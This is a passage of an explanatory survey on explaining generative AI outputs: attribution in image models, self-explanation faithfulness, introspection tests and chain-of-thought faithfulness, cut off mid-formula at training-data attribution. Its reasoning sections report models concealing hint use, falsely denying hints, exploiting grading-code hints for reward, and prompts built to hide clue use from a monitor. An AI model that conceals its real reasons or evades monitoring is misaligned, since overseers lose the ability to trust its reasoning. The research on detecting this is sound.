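Anyone who can send prompts to an image generator can test how the image depends on the words by changing them. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) does this systematically for models that edit an existing picture according to a written instruction. Its method, gSMILE, resembles ContextCite. It runs the model on a number of altered instructions, for example 30, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the words' scores. ContextCite measures the probability of the original answer, while gSMILE measures how far each output is from the original one, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that would turn one distribution of values into the other. An altered instruction counts for less in the fit the further its meaning is from the original. For "Transform the weather to make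 it snowing", the edited pictures showed snow when the altered instruction contained "snowing" and none when it didn't.

gSMILE gives each word one score for the whole picture, so it tests dependence without showing location. Its linear model also has trouble with repeated information, as ContextCite does. Dehghani's tests cover how well the linear model fits and how stable the scores are. Another, for accuracy, compares the scores with the words that ought to matter, and so is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

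Editing is easier than generation from scratch, because the original picture fixes most of the layout. When a model starts from noise, the seed has a large effect on the result. Suppose a dog's share of the picture has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds, and adding the word "huge" to the prompt raises that share by 3 points on average. If we compare 20 images made with the word and 20 made without it, all with different seeds, the standard error of the difference is √(2 · 10²/20), or 3.2 points, which is larger than the effect. If we use the same 20 seeds for both prompts and the paired sizes have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 1.0 point, which is small enough to detect the effect.

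A single fixed seed is enough to explain a single image, but the result may not hold for other seeds. A word might enlarge a dog with one seed and change its breed with another. Tang and colleagues' pilot experiments suggest that changing the prompt can also change the layout, even when the seed is fixed. A claim about what a word generally does needs an average over many seeds.

### When the picture takes shape

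According to a common view, layout forms in the early denoising steps and detail in the later ones. The arithmetic of noise gives a reason to expect this. In the newer models, a partly noisy image is

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and t falls from 1 to 0 during generation. At t = 0.9, a contrast of size 1 in the image has shrunk to 0.1, while the noise at each position has a standard deviation of 0.9. A detail that covers one position is therefore nine times weaker than the noise. But a shape that covers 16 × 16 positions is easier to detect, because averaging over 256 positions divides the noise by 16, to about 0.06. At this stage the model can respond to large shapes but not to fur or eyelashes.

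Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* reports that words with similar text vectors tend to have similar maps, but that this correlation weakens over the denoising steps. This makes sense if the words largely determine the maps at first and the emerging image has more influence later. Helbling and colleagues added different amounts of noise to photographs and found that FLUX located objects best at about the midpoint of the noise schedule, when much of the fine detail was still hidden. Because the photographs already had a layout, the experiment shows when the model can recognise objects, but not when their positions are set during generation.

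*Prompt-to-Prompt* relies on a similar order in Imagen, a Google model that first makes a 64 × 64 pixel image and then enlarges it. The researchers changed only the first stage, because it mostly determines composition and geometry. But we can't infer from this order of stages what happens first within the 64 × 64 stage.

The most direct test is to switch prompts partway through generation. We could start with "a dog on a beach", change to "a cat on a beach" after a certain number of steps, and keep the same seed. If the cat has the dog's position and pose, the steps before the switch had already fixed them. If a later switch gives a dog with slightly different fur, the steps before that switch had also fixed the kind of animal. Repeating this for every switching point would show when each feature stops depending on the word.

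A less disruptive test compares two prompts without letting the images drift apart. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, do this at chosen steps, as part of a method for tracing images to training data. They give the model the same noisy image twice, once with the target prompt and once with a prompt that differs in one factor, such as colour, and subtract the internal vectors:

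R(t) = H(x_t, t, target) − H(x_t, t, reference)

Because the noisy image is the same in both runs, R measures the immediate effect of that factor at step t. Guidance similarly compares the noise predictions for the full prompt and an empty one. But R misses effects that build up over several steps. If "dog" determined the layout at step 2, the noisy image at step 20 already contains a dog-shaped blur in both runs, so R(20) may be small even though the word was decisive.

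A heat map that averages attention over all the steps cannot show how attention to a word changed over time. Suppose the weight on "dog" is 0.6 on the left of the picture and 0.2 on the right in the first third of the steps, 0.4 on both sides in the second, and 0.2 and 0.6 in the last. The average is 0.4 on both sides, so the map doesn't show that attention moved from left to right. It would look the same if the order were reversed, although attention on the left could have very different effects early and late. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore keeps the maps of each step separate, so that users can see how the weights of two words change in the same area.

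Tang and colleagues found that including more steps, early or late, improved DAAM's outlines. But this also tests only location. Weighting the steps equally may give the best outline of the dog and still misrepresent when the word mattered.

Averaging attention heads also loses information. *Seg4Diff* found separate heads for a bear's ears and legs in the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 3, but averaging them produces a single bear-shaped map. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) proposes using only the heads that respond most to the relevant kind of concept. This may give a cleaner map, but testing whether those heads produced the ears would still require changing them during generation.

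## Can a model explain its own output when asked?

A language model's explanation of its own answer often helps others predict how the model will answer similar questions, but any single explanation may be wrong. A user who got the answer "Lyon" can ask the chatbot why it wrote that and get a reply in ordinary language. That reply is also generated text, and it may sound plausible without reflecting how the model produced the answer.

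### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Most self-explanations are a stated reason, a list of important words, or a counterfactual (a description of what would have changed the answer). Each implies something about how the model would respond to a different prompt, so we can test it by running that prompt.

| Form | What the chatbot might write about "Lyon" | What should happen if the explanation is faithful |
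|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | The report places the head office in Lyon. | If the report placed it in Lille, the answer should be "Lille". |
| Important words | "head office", "Lyon" | Removing these words should lower the probability of "Lyon" more than removing others. |
| Counterfactual | I would have answered "Paris" if page 1 had placed the head office in Paris. | With page 1 edited in this way, the answer should be "Paris". |

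The counterfactual explanation is the easiest to test because it specifies both the edit and the predicted result. If the user edits page 1 and the model still answers "Lyon" because page 9 also names the city, the explanation was wrong, although most readers would have accepted it.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested the faithfulness of counterfactuals, lists of important words, and redactions, in which the model blanks out the words that mattered. Faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. According to the study, there is no reason to trust freely worded explanations more, since these tests cannot evaluate them.

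A model's stated reason can fail to predict its choice in a related case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle can't explain both choices. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

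### Counterfactuals that a model writes for itself

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, four from the LLaMA-3 family and six from Qwen-2.5. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, and whether a statement followed from a short text.

In each test, the model classified a text, changed it as little as possible to reverse that classification, and then classified the edited text, or counterfactual. In the study's example, a model classifies "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative and produces the counterfactual "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." The counterfactual passes because the model classifies it as positive when the researchers submit it as a new input.

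However, this edit replaced all the criticism, so we don't know whether "dull" alone determined the classification. Changing only "dull" to "lively" and running the model again would test this. Any competent writer could also have made the review positive without knowing anything about the model. The share of edits that reverse the classification, called the flip rate, therefore partly measures editing skill. The study tested each model only on its own edits, so we can't use its results to separate this skill from self-knowledge.

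A counterfactual can also be faithful when the answer it explains is wrong. In the study's other example, the model wrongly answers that "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". The model then changes "An animal" to "A cat", and its answer becomes "no", so the edit identifies something the wrong answer depended on.

Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the average flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest LLaMA model to 89% for the largest. Across all the models, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

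Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three ways of asking for the edit. The plain prompt gave the model the text and its earlier classification in a new conversation. The second version continued the original conversation. The third, called rationale-guided, had the model first list the words that had caused its answer and then change only words from that list. For each version, the researchers measured what share of the edits fell on passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Averaging their figures over all 20 combinations of model and task gives:

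| Way of asking | Flip rate | Edits on passages marked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 62% | 40% |
| Original conversation continued | 65% | 43% |
| Rationale-guided | 63% | 46% |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that guidance made the explanations closer to human ones but less faithful. The evidence that they were closer is fairly consistent, since guidance gave the highest agreement with the annotators in 15 of the 20 combinations. Whether they were less faithful depends on the comparison. Guided edits reversed fewer answers than edits from the continued conversation in 13 combinations, but more than edits from the plain prompt in 11.

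The loss is clearest for the three largest Qwen models. Their guided edits reversed 84% of answers on average, compared with 90% with the plain prompt and 91% in the continued conversation. Perhaps restricting the edits to listed words left other evidence for the original answer in the text. Edits that looked more like human reasoning did not reverse more answers in these models, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human judgement to test faithfulness.

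### Do explanations help others predict the model?

An explanation should also help people predict how the model will answer a new question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the first phase, participants saw a question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer. The explanation was either a chain of thought or a justification written after the answer, and the two kinds were about equally useful.

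Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. With 700 questions per phase, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the predictions are independent, so it could be due to chance. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from practice, since the phase with explanations came second. Even so, explanations could do harm if they make people more certain without making them much more accurate.

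Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, and these seemed to benefit far more. GPT-3.5, the weaker one, gained about 31 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1 gained about 15. But unlike the volunteers, the judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted declining as a wrong prediction.

In one condition, GPT-3.5 guessed 57% of the time without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 84% to 88%. If we count each missing guess as a coin toss, the gain in overall accuracy shrinks from 33 points to 16.

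The gains also depended on how the researchers built the follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the seven sets. The other four contained controlled edits of the original question, which replaced a key term, adjusted a word such as "all" or "some", added background facts, or changed an assumption. Volunteers gained 6 points on questions with added facts and lost 2 points on those written by GPT-3.5. In four of six comparisons, the weaker judge gained most on questions with a replaced key term. The stronger judge gained little from explanations on questions with added facts, because it already predicted those answers well without them.

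The volunteers did worst on follow-up questions that changed an assumption, scoring below a coin toss both without explanations (36%) and with them (40%). One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered "no", explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and that the game would damage them. The follow-up was about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of pins. This change removes the first reason but not the second, and the explanation doesn't show which one decided the answer.

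Mayne and colleagues got more favourable results from 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and several Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. Most of their questions asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. The follow-up was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to it, with and without the explanation, and always had to guess. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that explanations removed,

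(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The average score across models was 43% on questions about diabetes but 6% on moral dilemmas.

Explanations were therefore useful on average, but between 5% and 15% were highly misleading: all five predictors got the follow-up wrong after reading them. Part of the remaining error came from randomness in the models' answers. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78%, compared with 36% using the model's explanations.

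### Does a model have special access to its own reasons?

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model cannot explain its own output when asked. Its main argument, taken from a 2024 paper by Advait Sarkar, is that a model generates an explanation by the same process as the answer, and that this process gives it no information about how the answer came about. The paper adds that asking for an explanation may itself change the answer, and that models tend to agree with their users.

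When a transformer writes an explanation, its attention heads can draw on the keys and values from the positions where it computed the answer. These contain intermediate results of the computation as well as information about the words. Some information about the earlier process is therefore available, which makes the main argument weaker than it seems. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses this information in its explanations.

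Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to tests that edit the prompt, because answers can vary between runs, a missing comma can change them, and a model may rely on what it learned in training once the important words are gone. These are good reasons to repeat each test and include control edits, but not to abandon testing. If removing a comma changes the answer as often as the edit that the explanation describes, the test doesn't support the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather treat explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, though they accept that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful one.

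The experiments look for privileged access, meaning a model's knowledge of its internal state that an outsider could not get from the same text. Apparent self-knowledge often fails this requirement. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work found that the model had relied on cues in the sentence that any reader could use.

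Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The model had seemed able to predict labels that researchers had computed from its internal activity. But a simple classifier did as well or better when given only the input words' vectors before any layer had processed them.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provided better evidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but point out that the model may have simulated its own response. A model could predict by simulation that it would write "Lyon"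 without having information about which sentence led to that answer.

Mayne and colleagues applied the same idea to explanations, replacing each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations removed more of the predictors' errors, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This was also true of the Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning before they answer, so access to hidden reasoning can't be the whole cause. But the borrowed explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so another capable model could have written most of what made these explanations useful.

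In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested internal access more directly. He added a vector representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked them whether they detected an injected "thought". According to Singh and colleagues, the models detected some of the injections and raised very few false alarms. The vector was not part of the text, so nobody could have known about it from reading the prompt.

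Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, because the version of Claude that Lindsey had tested was not available outside Anthropic. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original result, but they often reported an injection in the new trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. The models seem to have detected something unusual, rather than a change to their activations specifically.

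*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separates two abilities in Lindsey's experiment, arguing that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept. Neither this result nor Singh and colleagues' result proves that Claude lacks introspection. Singh and colleagues want future studies to show a separate monitoring process inside the model, and they cite 2026 work by Macar and colleagues as a first step.

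Other evidence also conflicts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond), although success on one task or in one model doesn't simply carry over to others. But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. The models' judgements matched their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

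Even a clear success in these experiments would not mean that a model can explain an ordinary answer, because detecting a strong artificial signal is a different task from identifying which of several sentences led to "Lyon". Ablating the sentences is still the better evidence for that, and the model's explanation is useful for choosing which ones to ablate first.

### Asking about an image

A user can't ask an image diffusion model to explain its output, because the model predicts noise and doesn't produce text. If someone typed "Why is the dog on the left?", the model would treat the question as a description and generate another picture.

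A chat assistant can answer questions about an image, but often it did not make the image itself. In a common arrangement, a language model writes a prompt and sends it to a separate image model. Suppose a user asks for a dog on a beach, and the assistant sends the prompt "a golden retriever on a sandy beach at sunset". If the user asks why the dog is a golden retriever, the assistant can correctly reply that it put the breed in the prompt, as long as the prompt is still in the conversation. If the user then asks why it chose that breed, the assistant has to explain the language model's own output, and its answer needs the same tests as any other self-explanation.

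The prompt doesn't explain why the dog is on the left. The assistant might write that it placed the dog there to balance the setting sun, but it didn't choose the position and has no access to the image model's attention or denoising steps. Generating more images from the same prompt with different seeds would show whether the dog's position depended largely on the starting noise. An assistant that can view the finished picture can describe where the dog is, but it has no more information about the cause than any other viewer.

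Even a correct report of the prompt doesn't show what each word did. The assistant may attribute the orange light to "at sunset", but the image model might have produced the same light from a beach prompt without those words. The user can check by deleting "at sunset" and generating the image again with the same seed.

Some systems may use a single network for both the conversation and the image. That network could then use some of its own intermediate results to explain the picture, as a language model can when it explains an answer. We would still have to test the explanation by changing the prompt.

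## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A model's chain of thought often contains steps that its answer depended on, but it can leave out anything the model computed without writing it down. How much it leaves out seems to depend largely on whether the model needed the text to reach the answer.

### Why it matters that the reasoning comes first

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so it can draw on that reasoning when it writes the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced it. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can do one after another. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the result enters at the first layer again and the next step can build on it.

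Suppose the annual report in the prompt gives last year's sales as €240 million and this year's growth as 15%, and a user asks for this year's sales. The model writes "15% of 240 is 36, so sales were 276" and answers €276 million. It may have used this calculation to reach its answer. But it can still attend to the prompt while it writes the answer, so it may instead have copied 276 from a table on page 9 of the report. The calculation is correct either way, but it explains the answer only if the model used it.

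### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, adding features that favoured one option, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers in the worked examples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, these features influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that if a question could affect the answer only through the written reasoning, similar reasoning should lead to similar answers. The biasing features changed the answers anyway, so they must have affected them more directly.

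Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, and had another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged using the hint. There were six kinds of hint:

- the user's own opinion
- an earlier answer presented as the model's own
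- a black square next to the hinted option, as in the worked examples
- metadata that contained the answer
- the code of a grading program
- a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. A model that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

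Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Among these, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint in 53.9% of cases when it was the user's opinion, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as their own earlier answer. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

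A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the final answer. That seems too strong, since a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning and a keyword can appear in a passage that rejects the hint. But a user who reads only the final answer will miss many of these influences.

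### Do the newest models still use hints?

Anthropic had stated in documentation for several recent models that hint tests no longer worked well because the models rarely used the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post about a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. The project tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a wrong opinion from the user, but it followed black squares on 24% of the questions where they marked a wrong option. A person designed the experiments and AI agents ran them. The post's author is about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

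All thirty models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from chance, because the researchers tested correct hints only on questions the model had previously got wrong, and a model may do better on a second attempt. When they dropped every question the model had ever answered correctly without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points. The rest may arise because a model can find good arguments for a correct answer, so its reasoning needs the hint less.

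The earlier studies have the same problem. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took 52 GPQA questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered wrongly and asked them again without any hint. The model got 16 of them right. If researchers attribute such changes to a hint, they will count honest reasoning as unfaithful. Chen and colleagues corrected for guessing, but they assumed that chance changes are spread evenly over the options, when in fact they favour the correct one.

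The scores also depend on the judge. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. For hints given as a user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Redwood post gives an example of why judges disagree. A medical question asked what to do when a competent patient refuses insulin, and the prompt included grading code that marked seeking a legal guardian as correct. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the code several times in its reasoning and considered following it, but chose to respect the refusal. Its visible response then argued for a guardian and never mentioned the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the reasoning had acknowledged the hint, while the older Claude 3 Opus judged that it hadn't, because R1 had argued against using it.

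### Silence and false statements

If a hint changes an answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still be ones the model used. A false denial is worse because it leads the reader to rule out the real cause. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote sentences such as "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint. Reasoning can also credit a hint that had no effect. The hint test can't detect this error if it examines only answers that changed. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts therefore count both kinds of error when they train models to reason more faithfully.

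Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have often mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones, though no readable explanation can be complete. In three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava then generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was a black square or metadata, the chance hardly rose.

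They take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A user normally reads one response, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Their second experiment gives better evidence that incomplete reasoning can matter. It separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let x be the original prompt and x_h the prompt with the hint, and let c and c_h be the reasoning that the model wrote for each. With p as the probability of the hinted answer,

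direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

effect through the reasoning = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

both averaged over many questions. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence gives 0.50, so the effect through the reasoning is 0.40.

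When the hint was a professor's opinion, its effect on the answer through the written reasoning was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The hint changed what the models wrote, and the changed text then influenced the answer. This doesn't establish that the text gave the real reasons, because an argument invented to support the hinted option, ending with "so the answer is B", would also raise the probability of B.

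### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Other tests change the written reasoning. In the sales example, we could replace 36 with 30 and let the model continue. An answer of 270 would mean that the model used the written number, while an answer of 276 would suggest that it reached the answer another way or corrected the mistake.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. In one problem, 24% of television owners had at least four, and the researchers changed this to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model continued with the wrong number, arrived at 6%,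 which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The last two columns of this table give, roughly, the average share of answers that changed across all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
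| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer, even when its reasoning was changed or removed. On algebra problems, removing all of the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On logic problems, the answer often depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning barely improved accuracy.

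Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways in which written reasoning might help a model without showing how it reached its answer. To check whether the model used the extra tokens for calculations it never wrote down, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy was no better than when the model answered immediately. To check whether the exact wording carried information that people can't read, they had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same for almost all tasks. Both results concern a model that predates those that reason at length.

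An unchanged answer has at least two possible explanations. The model may have settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning, which would make the reasoning a justification after the fact, though possibly an accurate one. It may also have had two sufficient routes to the answer, as when a report names the head office on two pages. Larger models seem to have such alternatives more often. In seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. The same was true for addition problems, and for a model of a given size, reasoning mattered less when the sums were easier.

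A model that continues reasoning after a mistake can also correct it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it, at up to five places in each chain of thought. The deletion alone can change the answer, so the corrupted reasoning should be compared with reasoning that stops at the same place but contains no mistake.

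The tests of dependence often disagree with the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava replaced reasoning that hadn't mentioned a hint with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings. In later tests on a larger ordinary model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the highest figure was 72%, with black squares as the hint. But when the metadata contained the answer, removing the reasoning usually didn't change the model's answer. This makes sense because a model that can copy an answer from the prompt doesn't need to work it out.

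### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They were responding to the common practice of treating chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought did this. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 38% (16 of 42).

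Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, emphasise that a model's written reasoning is useful for detecting unwanted behaviour. The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. According to Zaman and Srivastava, both describe monitoring the reasoning as valuable but caution against relying on it alone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-authored both papers.

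METR tested whether a model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that they had failed all ten times they tried, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase (54) and adding 4,002. METR also asked each model to solve the clues with no reasoning, to find out which ones it could use without writing anything out.

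METR examined 21,272 responses in which a model used a clue that required written reasoning. In only three did the reasoning plausibly omit both the main steps and any mention of the clue. By a stricter standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, the reasoning was unreliable even for hard clues. METR also had people write prompts designed to hide the use of clues. One told the model to pretend that it felt its answers from trees and stars. The model then gave a false source for its numbers in its reasoning but still wrote out the calculation, including that 56,892 divided by 100 leaves a remainder of 92.

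Next, METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. It detected an average of 99% even when the models could read the clue at a glance. The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, because if one response in 1,000 used a clue, fewer than 3% of the responses o3 flagged would have used one. The task may also have been artificially easy, because the responses without clues came from easier problems and an unnatural prompt pushed the models to use the clues.

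The two sides' evidence covers different tasks. The low acknowledgement rates come mainly from multiple-choice questions with hints that a model can use without writing out any reasoning. METR expects similar gaps in the written reasoning when a model is influenced by an applicant's sex or race in a CV, or agrees with a user to please them. METR's favourable results come from mathematics problems with clues that take several steps to decode, and it expects them to extend to other behaviour that needs planning, such as writing code to cheat a grading program. Neither experiment covers most of what people ask chatbots for, such as summaries and advice, although Young mentions earlier work that found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too.

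Models also differ in monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from a model's written reasoning what influenced it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that, with a Stanford professor's opinion in the prompt, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 81.7% and the larger Qwen 2.5 72B, which developers had tuned to follow instructions but not to reason at length, scored 43.9%. Newer models may not continue this improvement. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports reduced monitorability.

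### When users see only a summary

Many commercial products don't show the model's original reasoning. According to the Redwood post, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and every GPT and Gemini model tested provide only a summary. The summary looks like a chain of thought, but it is a separate text that the model didn't use to produce the answer.

If a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, an outsider can't tell whether the reasoning omitted the hint or the summary dropped it. This makes it hard to interpret the post's finding that GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them. Both results come from summaries, so summarising alone doesn't explain the drop in acknowledgements, but a change in how OpenAI produces the summaries could.

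Users who see only a summary of the reasoning also can't run the tests that cut or corrupt it. Replacing 36 with 30 in a summary of the sales calculation can't show whether the model used the 36, because the answer depended on the original text. AT2 needs that text too, to score individual thoughts. Users can still add and remove hints in the prompt and see whether the answer changes, which tests a hint's influence without relying on any account of the reasoning.

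## How can an output be traced to the documents a language model was trained on?

Anyone who has a model's training data can quickly find documents that match an output. Finding the documents the output depended on is much harder, because it requires retraining the model or estimating what retraining would do. Suppose a user asks where the company's head office is, without pasting in the annual report, and the model writes "The head office is in Lyon." The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so deleting parts of it can't show where "Lyon" came from.

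A user who asks which documents an answer came from may want those that contain the same words, those that support the claim, or those that changed what the model writes. If the answer is that a company is based in Lyon, a page about another company may contain the same sentence without supporting the claim. A news report that the company "moved its headquarters to Lyon" supports the claim in different words. If 500 pages repeat the fact, all of them support it, but removing any one of them from the training data would probably leave the answer unchanged.

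To check whether a document supports a claim, someone has to read the document and judge whether the claim follows from it. This can confirm the claim without explaining why the model wrote it, as with the citations that chatbots add to their answers.

### Searching for the same words

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, scores a document by the words it shares with a query:

score = Σ idf(w) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b · length/average length))

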